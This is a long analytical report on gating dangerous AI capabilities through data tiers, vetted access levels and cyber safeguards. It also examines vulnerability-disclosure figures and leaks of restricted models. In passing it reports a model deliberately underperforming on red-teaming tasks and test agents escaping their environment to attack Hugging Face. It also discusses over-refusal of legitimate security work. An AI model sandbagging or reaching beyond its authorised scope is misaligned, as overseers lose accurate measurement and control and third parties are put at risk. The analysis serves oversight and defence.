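| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, detection of unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as the species they infect | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
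| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the intended use | Guarded computing environments, decoy data |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance | Records of the data's origin, facial recognition |

The higher levels assume that a model learns more about danger from experimental measurements, such as how a mutation changes a virus's behaviour, than from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be true, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness (how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for the most worrying traits, public databases may already contain much of what the scheme is meant to protect, and the levels would need revision.

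The proposal calls for an independent Pathogen Data Board to write exact rules that would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and local committees would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone could appeal to a neutral body. The proposal responds to problems with the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, where scientists have waited months and found decisions hard to challenge. It would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since doctors and vaccine makers would need the data quickly.

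### Trusted research environments

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep data at the two highest levels inside trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems that let scientists analyse data without taking a copy. The method already works for health records. For example, OpenSAFELY lets approved researchers study patient records in England.

1. The operator checks the researcher and institution, and both sign an agreement that limits the purpose.
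2. The researcher sends code to the environment.
3. The code runs on isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet.
4. A reviewer checks the results, and only approved results leave.

A reviewer of patient records looks for details that could identify someone. Reviewing pathogen data would also require recognising dangerous sequences or instructions, which takes different expertise.

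A trained AI model is even harder to check than other outputs. Its weights may preserve much of the information in the guarded data, even if they contain no readable copy of it. The proposal would therefore bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data. Researchers could use such a model inside the environment but couldn't publish it in the usual way.

Existing environments already serve many researchers, but mostly for statistics rather than large AI training runs. Large training runs need secure access to far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Some of the proposed technology is also immature. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to hide sensitive data throughout a research process, even from the system's own administrators.

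### Controlling the user, the data or the output

| What is controlled | While the developer hosts the model | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The developer can vet people, watch their requests and close accounts | The developer may vet the first recipients, but they can pass on copies |
| The data | Missing data limits what every user can do | The limit remains until someone obtains the data and retrains the model |
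| The output | Classifiers or reviewers can stop an answer | Users can remove the developer's filters, but outside checks, such as a DNA maker's screening of orders, still work |

Hosted models allow the most precise control, because a developer can give a vaccine team an answer that it refuses to give an unvetted user. Leaving data out of training is less precise, because the vaccine team loses the same ability as the unvetted user unless it can work with the data in a trusted research environment.

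Of the three, only data controls can still limit the model itself once its weights are public, and they have to be in place beforehand. They should work best for new, unpublished measurements from costly experiments, and can do little about viral sequences that are already online. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good data controls could make it safer to publish models, since a criminal who downloaded one would lack the data to retrain it. That requires other countries with major laboratories to adopt similar rules, because one public copy of the data abroad would be enough to retrain the model.

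Data levels would probably be less effective for general models, because these learn much of their biology from papers and textbooks. Vetting the users of general models works only until a comparable open-weight model appears. If that took four to eight months, as it has in cybersecurity, there would be time to improve DNA screening and disease surveillance, but seldom enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

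## Developers' tests of what each access level unlocks

Vetting and login rules are justified only if approval changes what a model will do. In August 2026, OpenAI published a cybersecurity test of this, called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. OpenAI sent requests to its models at different access levels and counted how often each one responded. The requests cover work such as building chains of exploits, getting past a login, and gaining more rights on a system than a user should have.

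| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test counts responses as "completed" tasks, so a model that writes an exploit gets credit whether or not the exploit works. A model could also get credit for worse work than it is capable of. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed in this way on some red-teaming tasks.

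The test is a convincing measure of refusals, because the gap between 2.0% and 95.0% is far too large to be due to chance in any reasonable set of requests. The exact figure of 95.0% is less reliable, since OpenAI wrote the requests and also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to answer requests of this kind.

Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and its score of 57.3% helps explain why. If a penetration test needs five advanced requests in a row and the outcome of each is independent, all five would get through about 6% of the time (0.573⁵). At a score of 95.0%, they would get through about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In practice, refusals cluster around certain topics, so some tests would finish without a refusal and others would stop at the first step.

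The low figures are also averages, so they don't show whether a criminal could get an answer by repeating a request. GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate could mean that it has a 1.5% chance of answering any forbidden request each time someone asks, in which case a criminal who tried 46 times would have an even chance of an answer. It could also mean that the model always answers the same few requests and always refuses the rest, in which case repeating a request would not help.

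### Why Daybreak Blue barely changes the rate

On the public version, a request has to pass both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals. Blue removes the classifiers, but this makes little difference in this test because the model itself refuses 98% of the requests.

On these figures, the public classifiers stopped about a quarter of the requests that the model would have answered (0.5 of 2.0 percentage points). That estimate is uncertain, because in a set of 200 requests the difference would be a single request. The test also does not measure how good the classifiers are, because they might have caught nearly all of the other 98%, which the model would have refused anyway.

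The test consists of more aggressive work than Blue is meant for, so its results do not show that Blue is useless. In an example with invented numbers, a security team sends 1,000 legitimate requests, of which 950 are routine and 50 are advanced. The public safeguards block 10% of the routine requests and Blue blocks 2%, so Blue cuts the number of blocked routine requests from 95 to 19. About 49 of the advanced requests fail either way. The team's total number of failed requests therefore falls by more than half, from about 144 to 68.

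In May, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 with trusted access could handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive workflows", but it gave no number. Measuring this share would require a second set of requests, drawn from ordinary defensive work.

### The same request at different levels

OpenAI published example answers in May and August that show what each access level allowed. The first two rows below are from May, when the general model was GPT-5.5, and the last is from August, when it was GPT-5.6 Sol.

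| Request | General model, public | General model, trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and document an exploit for a published flaw | Blocked or declined | Completed | Not shown | Not yet released |
| Run the exploit against a named live website | Not shown | Declined | Wrote the attack workflow and tested it locally | Not yet released |
| Write a tool that decrypts Chrome's cookies without the system's permission prompt | Declined | Declined | Declined | Completed |

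The first two requests involve the same exploit and differ only in the target, which is a test server in the first and a website that might belong to anyone in the second. In response to the second, GPT-5.5 offered instead to help plan a check limited to systems the organisation owned.

The cookie tool is a problem because of the technique it uses. Under Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write the tool, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. What a tier permits therefore depends on the model as well, so a customer can't tell from the tier's name alone. OpenAI can also change what a tier permits with each release without changing who qualifies.

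### Permission and skill

A model may fail a security task because it refuses or because it isn't good enough. Most benchmarks combine the two in one score:

score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempts that succeed

A model that refuses half the tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest scores 40%. If its developer removes the refusals and changes nothing else, the model scores 80% and appears to have doubled in skill.

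*Pentest Tests*, by raesene, reports penetration tests of 22 models and distinguishes models that tried and failed from those that refused or were blocked, a difference that a table of successes alone would hide. In one scenario, etcd, a database that stores the settings of a cluster of servers, was left open without a login. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited it, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 failed to, Claude Fable 5 refused, and GPT-5.5 was blocked.

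The May preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, but the full version, released in June, also scored higher on benchmarks. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that the full version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, the full version scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. These gains may reflect better skills, fewer refusals or both.

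OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it also trained for specialist skills, with the general model GPT-5.6 Sol in four tests. One was ExploitGym, which came from a collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). OpenAI had rebuilt its version of ExploitGym before the August tests, so the August results can't be compared with those from June.

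| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | GPT-5.6-Cyber did better |
| OpenAI's zero-day test | Find unknown flaws in current open-source code, prove their impact and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber did better |
| OpenAI's discovery and report test | Find serious flaws in a code base, prove them and write a good report | GPT-5.6 Sol did better |
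| ExploitBench | Turn a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a full exploit, with more defences switched on and less information | GPT-5.6 Sol did better within 300 steps; the gap narrowed at 600 |

OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost the report test because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. That is a drawback for defenders, since a maintainer has to understand a flaw before fixing it. A team with access to both models might use GPT-5.6-Cyber to build the exploit and GPT-5.6 Sol to write it up. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason longer and use more tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, so its better results may cost more.

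A more capable model can also be more restricted. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) describes a model that solved every task in a hard exploit test, but that OpenAI limited to code review and patching at release. For someone who needs an exploit, a weaker model with fewer restrictions is more useful.

### Outside tests

Most outside tests measure a model's skill. Irregular, an AI security laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on offensive security challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber set (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

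The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder test on a cyber range, a practice network built for simulated attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its most difficult range in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what a fully permissive version could do in the wrong hands, but customers cannot infer from them what Blue or Red will allow.

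OpenAI trained its November model, GPT-6 Cyber, from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and an outside tester, Irregular, differ on how much better the new model is. OpenAI wrote that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. For short tasks, then, the main benefit of GPT-6 Cyber to customers may be fewer refusals.

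### Wrongly blocked work

A safeguard can mistakenly answer a request it should have refused or block one it should have allowed. The completion rate measures neither mistake, because it is calculated without regard to who is asking.

Raesene's etcd scenario has the same ambiguity. The tester probably controlled the database. If so, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 stopped legitimate work that older Claude models completed. One scenario can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with defenders' complaints about refusals, which Axios reported in August.

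Anthropic measured an 85% drop in blocks after retraining its biology classifier, but this figure doesn't show what share of the remaining blocks were mistakes. Applicants to the company's cyber programme would also benefit from knowing how often its safeguards block work that their tier permits.

A developer could measure how accurately each tier separates permitted from forbidden requests by taking a random sample of requests from approved users and asking independent experts which ones the approval covered. It could then publish the share of permitted requests that were blocked and the share of forbidden requests that were answered. Both rates are needed because a developer could lower the first by removing safeguards, or the second by refusing everything. The obstacle is confidentiality, since the reviewers would have to read about unfixed flaws in customers' systems, and customers with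 zero data retention have arranged for no outsider to see their conversations.

### Staying within authorised targets

A permissive model may also attack something that its user never asked it to touch. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI designed a test called ExploitGym Honeypot with that incident in mind. The model receives a difficult task in an environment where the supporting services are deliberately easy to break into, and any attack on those services counts as a violation.

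Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber broke the limits in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. Those runs used no safety instructions. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it added the safety instructions it uses in deployment.

The improvement is large, but the test may have been too small to show that the instructions helped. A rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs. If OpenAI did about that many with the instructions, zero violations would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. The test also resembles the training, which included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, as Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters, according to Johnson. The model may do less well when the opportunity for a violation looks different.

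OpenAI's honeypot test is probably the most useful of its measurements for an honest penetration tester, because a contract normally covers some systems and excludes others. But it relies on the user setting truthful limits, so it offers no protection against a dishonest user. A criminal with an approved account can list the victim's servers as authorised targets, and a model that follows instructions well will stay within that list.

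The completion rate also doesn't show whether a less restricted model reduces harm overall, which depends on who holds the accounts and what they do with the answers. A laboratory test that sends the same requests to every model holds both constant. Moving from Blue to GPT-5.6-Cyber raises the rate from 2.0% to 95.0% whether the account's owner or a thief is using it.

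## What admitted defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic has published running totals from Project Glasswing since May 2026. In early June, it reported that its first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), it reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical.

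The October total is thirteen times the partners' June total, but it counts all flaws, while the June total counts only severe ones. A fairer comparison is between 10,000 severe flaws in June and 33,000 in October, though the October figure also includes Anthropic's own scans and may include work by the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June. About a quarter of the flaws in the October total are rated severe. The share was similar at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies. It found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's May progress report.

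### The partner survey

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that covered only some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that firms such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch never appear in Anthropic's public records. The open-source figure is easier to check because Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of that work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the dashboard listed 6,009 confirmed flaws on 2 November, which fits the 5,500 that Anthropic had announced four weeks earlier.

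Anthropic called its October figures a likely undercount and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher". If this refers to all 129,000 vulnerabilities, the total would be at least 645,000. But the remark directly follows a sentence about severe flaws, so it may refer only to those, which would mean at least about 165,000 severe flaws. The Reuters report in Claims Journal doesn't say how many partners were surveyed or how the factor of five was calculated.

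Multiplying the reported total by five would make sense if a fifth of the partners answered and the others found as many flaws on average. An example with invented numbers shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose 40 of 200 partners answered, and the ten largest of them found 100,000 of the 129,000 flaws. The other 30 then found about 970 each. If the 160 partners who did not answer were similar to those 30, they would add about 155,000 flaws, and the true total would be 2.2 times the reported one. If the survey had missed the largest firms instead, the true total could be more than five times the reported one.

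The missing partners may well have found less, because firms with good results may be keener to report them and partners that joined in June had at most two months to search before the July cut-off. The figure of 129,000 is therefore much better supported than any larger estimate made by multiplying it.

The totals also lack a comparison group. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but they had probably also put more people and computing time into the search. Public models find many flaws too. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. To measure what restricted access added, someone would have to run Mythos and the best public model on the same code with the same budget, then count the flaws that only Mythos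 found. Mosk's comparison with Chinese technology firms comes closest, but it measures what firms disclosed and can't show how many of those flaws a public model would have found.

### From candidate to patch

Much of the confusion about these numbers comes from counting different things as "vulnerabilities". Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a candidate report, in which a model flags a possible flaw, from an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainer has confirmed. An accepted vulnerability may still go unfixed for months.

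The table below shows how many candidate flaws passed each step of Anthropic's open-source work. The company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainer. The May column covers only candidates that the model rated high or critical, while the November column covers all severities.

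| Stage | 22 May, rated high or critical | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 | 217 or 629 |

Some maintainers ask Anthropic to send candidate flaws without checking them first, so the reported flaws include unconfirmed ones. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports.

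The model was better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they were. Reviewers checked some of the candidates it rated high or critical in May and found that 90.6% were real, but they agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 candidates with those ratings and estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 severe flaws. The estimate assumes that the reviewed candidates were typical of the rest, which they would not be if reviewers had started with the most convincing ones.

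Most candidates have never reached a human reviewer. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its capacity to check findings by hand was still the bottleneck. The gap has since widened. Between late summer and 2 November, the dashboard gained 11,813 candidates while the number reviewed rose by 1,368, which is nearly nine new candidates for every one reviewed.

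### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

The two patch figures for November come from different counts. On 2 November, Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, marked 217 of 5,087 reported flaws (about 4%) as fixed. Four weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches (about 12%) for the same flaws, spread over 680 projects. The reason for the difference is unclear, though the ledger may lag because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. In May, maintainers had fixed 6% of reported flaws across all severities.

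In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, compared the lower figure of 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had not reviewed most of the 37,966. VulnCheck's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low. Its researcher Patrick Garrity, who has tracked Glasswing since April, found 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although a CVE entry doesn't always mean that a patch exists.

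VulnCheck's figures on duplicates are more troubling, because the ledger listed only 2 in early September but 1,670 in early November. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The jump may partly reflect late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, but the company also reports that separate searches increasingly turn up the same flaws. A duplicate is usually a real flaw, so it does not count against the model's accuracy, but it means that someone else found the flaw too, and that person could have been an attacker.

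In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before publication, though this reason has weakened with time. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers had also told Anthropic that the reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some had asked it to send them more slowly.

Anthropic also said that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. The average will rise as maintainers patch the difficult ones.

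### Firefox

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much a well-staffed owner can fix in its own code. The earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. When Mozilla tested Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity. In April it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. By comparison, Anthropic knew of 75 severe open-source flaws that had been patched by late May.

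Pesoli and colleagues describe a system that Mozilla built around a model, using its existing fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. The system generated test cases, ran many of them at once, removed duplicates and connected the results to Mozilla's bug tracking. It also tested patches and prepared them for release. The people who received the reports could change the code and decide when to ship it.

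The Firefox result is good evidence that a capable maintainer can fix a large number of flaws once they are found. It is weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from Mythos. The second search found about twelve times as many flaws as the first, but Mozilla's tools and effort may also have differed between the two.

Other companies that own their code report similar progress. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though some of these may be much less serious than a vulnerability. Neither the June nor the October announcement gave a total for fixes in partners' own products. At launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed,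 as far as it could disclose them. The May update came within that period and gave patch counts for open-source software, but only examples from companies.

### Less time to repair

In November, Anthropic decided to shorten the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the period will fall from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing the full technical details.

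The company argues that AI has undermined two assumptions behind the old period for keeping a flaw private: that fixes would be written at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw private for longer protects users only while attackers don't know about it.

Anthropic could publish flaws before a patch exists, since the typical vendor in Lbath and colleagues' sample needed more than three months. Anthropic has already missed its own, longer deadline. In November it still hadn't published some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. It will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It also promises to include a patch with each report where possible and to agree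 on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone will depend heavily on how generously Anthropic applies those promises.

### After the patch

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when a fix reaches the original project, but users are still exposed until they install it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections, and built an exploit for it. An attacker could use the exploit to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The wolfSSL project has fixed the library, but makers of devices that use it must then build updates, and owners must install them.

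The Glasswing totals do not cover whether organisations have installed the patches. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this step as difficult for hospitals and public utilities, where updates can interrupt services. A rapid increase in patches could temporarily leave such organisations with more published but unpatched flaws on their networks.

Data on exploitation are also hard to interpret. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. Garrity sees this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because it aims to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar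 flaws found by other people, and how many of the 442 had a patch before they became public. Even then, they could only estimate how many attacks the programme prevented.

Anthropic's May report describes one case in which Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to obtain the money. This did not involve finding software flaws, and the vulnerability totals do not include such benefits.

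### Money and staff for repairs

In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It said this when announcing its Cyber Mission, a long-term programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software. OpenAI's support for defenders includes $1 billion in credits for using its models.

Most of Anthropic's financial support also consists of credits. In April, it committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing participants, along with donations of $2.5 million to the Linux Foundation for two open-source security programmes and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, it added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that patch widely used open-source projects, automate scanning and repair, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Credits make up about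 97% of these three commitments.

Credits help with repairs because models can draft patches and tests. But credits cannot pay a maintainer's wages, and someone who understands the program still has to read each patch. The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new security problems.

On 2 November, about 31,600 of Anthropic's candidates had not been through outside review. Checking them all would cost roughly $1.6 million to $15.8 million, based on the $50 to $500 per report that Pesoli and colleagues' assumptions for Firefox imply. The upper figure is less than an eighth of the $135 million that Anthropic has committed in credits. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing and releasing patches, and enough skilled reviewers may not be available at any price. Still, it suggests that a moderate amount of cash for reviewers would ease the shortage more than further credits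 for finding flaws.

Anthropic's new OSS Scanner service gives open-source projects that join free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. It sends the findings to maintainers without human review, which removes the queue at Anthropic but leaves busy volunteers to spend time checking them. VulnCheck looked at 34 reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The curl project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted 6 as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on 9. It had therefore accepted about a quarter of the reports it had decided on, far below the 94% of candidates that Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed across all projects. Curl is a single project whose code people have examined closely for years, so others may see better results.

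Organisations that run power grids, water systems and transport networks mostly use equipment and software that other companies make, so a list of flaws is of limited use to them without someone to test and install the updates. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program offers them models, research on current threats and engineers who work on site. It also draws on the expertise of security companies, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Engineers can get available patches installed, a step that credits alone do not cover, but each engineer can work at only a few sites at once.

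Organisations outside these programmes benefit when a supplier fixes software they use, provided they install the update. The Glasswing totals don't measure how these organisations have fared. A regional hospital may now run safer software than in April, or it may have a longer list of updates it hasn't had time to install. To find out, researchers would have to track unpatched systems and break-ins at similar hospitals with and without support.

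## Reported leaks, misuse and accidents

Restricted capabilities can reach the wrong people in six main ways, and some are much easier to stop than others.

| What goes wrong | Example | What ends the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor gets in | A criminal passes the checks as a security researcher | The developer closes the account |
| An admitted person turns | A tester at an approved firm attacks a company that never hired it | The firm or the developer removes the tester |
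| Someone breaks into an account or supplier | A thief steals an API key or gets in through a contractor's systems | The owner cancels the key or shuts out the intruder |
| A member resells access | An approved firm lets unvetted customers type in their own requests | The developer closes the firm's account |
| A finding leaks before the fix | Word of a flaw spreads while the vendor is still writing the patch | Users install the patch |
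| Someone steals the model | An intruder copies the weights | Nothing, because the developer can't recall the copies |

While a model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, that company can stop misuse once someone notices it. But an attacker can use a leaked finding or a stolen model without an account.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented leak of a restricted model began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source.

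According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased AI models. They guessed the web address of Mythos Preview from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that some of their knowledge of these names came from an earlier breach, in which hackers took information from Mercor, an AI training startup. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors also seems to have helped the group.

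The case therefore appears to involve both a compromised supplier and an insider who abused legitimate access. The group apparently got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, without an impostor having to pass Anthropic's vetting. The rules for admitted users apply to customers, so they did not cover this route, and even perfect checks on applicants would have missed the group.

Anthropic confirmed less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that vendor, which it did not name. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. Later coverage adds little independent support. SiliconANGLE (2026) drew on Bloomberg's account, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026),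 a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, cites a Reuters report from the following day.

Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, and the group said it acted out of curiosity. Outsiders cannot check either statement. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the problem from the report, though it may have noticed something earlier. For at least two weeks, unvetted people used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

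Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation or said what it changed as a result. In June it required new Glasswing members to meet its security requirements first, and its higher tiers now limit users, devices and outbound traffic. There is no evidence that these rules were a response to the April incident, and they might not have prevented it. Hardware keys protect against stolen passwords, but an employee could still log in and let friends use the session. Limiting access to approved network addresses would stop outsiders who connect from home, but not those who work through the supplier's own computers.

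David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the member companies had probably received access, and that a leak was bound to happen. Some invented numbers show why he may be right. Suppose 200 organisations each give the model to 25 people, and each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then:

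1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With 75 people at each organisation, the chance of a leak rises to about 78%. A developer that admits thousands of users probably can't prevent every leak, so it should plan to detect them quickly.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In October, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the firm a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in in less than 12 hours, through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT.

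Cathedral says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. The firm says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but says they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing coverage in The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

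Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about Cathedral's conduct and the seriousness of its findings. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, failing to disclose all of its testing and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Chowdhary says the test was part of Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a tester can start with permission and then go beyond it. Cathedral's report was still a draft in late October, and neither company had named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders had little basis for settling the dispute.

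Nobody obtained a restricted model in this case, but the stolen information could have helped someone get one. Sales records may show which companies are customers and whom to contact there, which would help a criminal write a convincing fake login request. Personnel records could help an intelligence service choose an employee to bribe or impersonate. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already a huge problem for everyone.

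Both the Discord group and Cathedral gained access through suppliers. Two incidents are too few to show that this is the most common route, but they are consistent with the earlier worked example, in which stolen access caused more misuse than false applications.

### Stolen weights

The Discord group used Mythos Preview on servers where others could still cut off the group's access, which would be impossible if someone had stolen the model's weights.

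Lindner inferred from the group's success that China must already have breached the model. A foreign intelligence service may well be better at gaining access than hobbyists, but the group's success shows only that there was an opening, not that a state used it or copied any weights.

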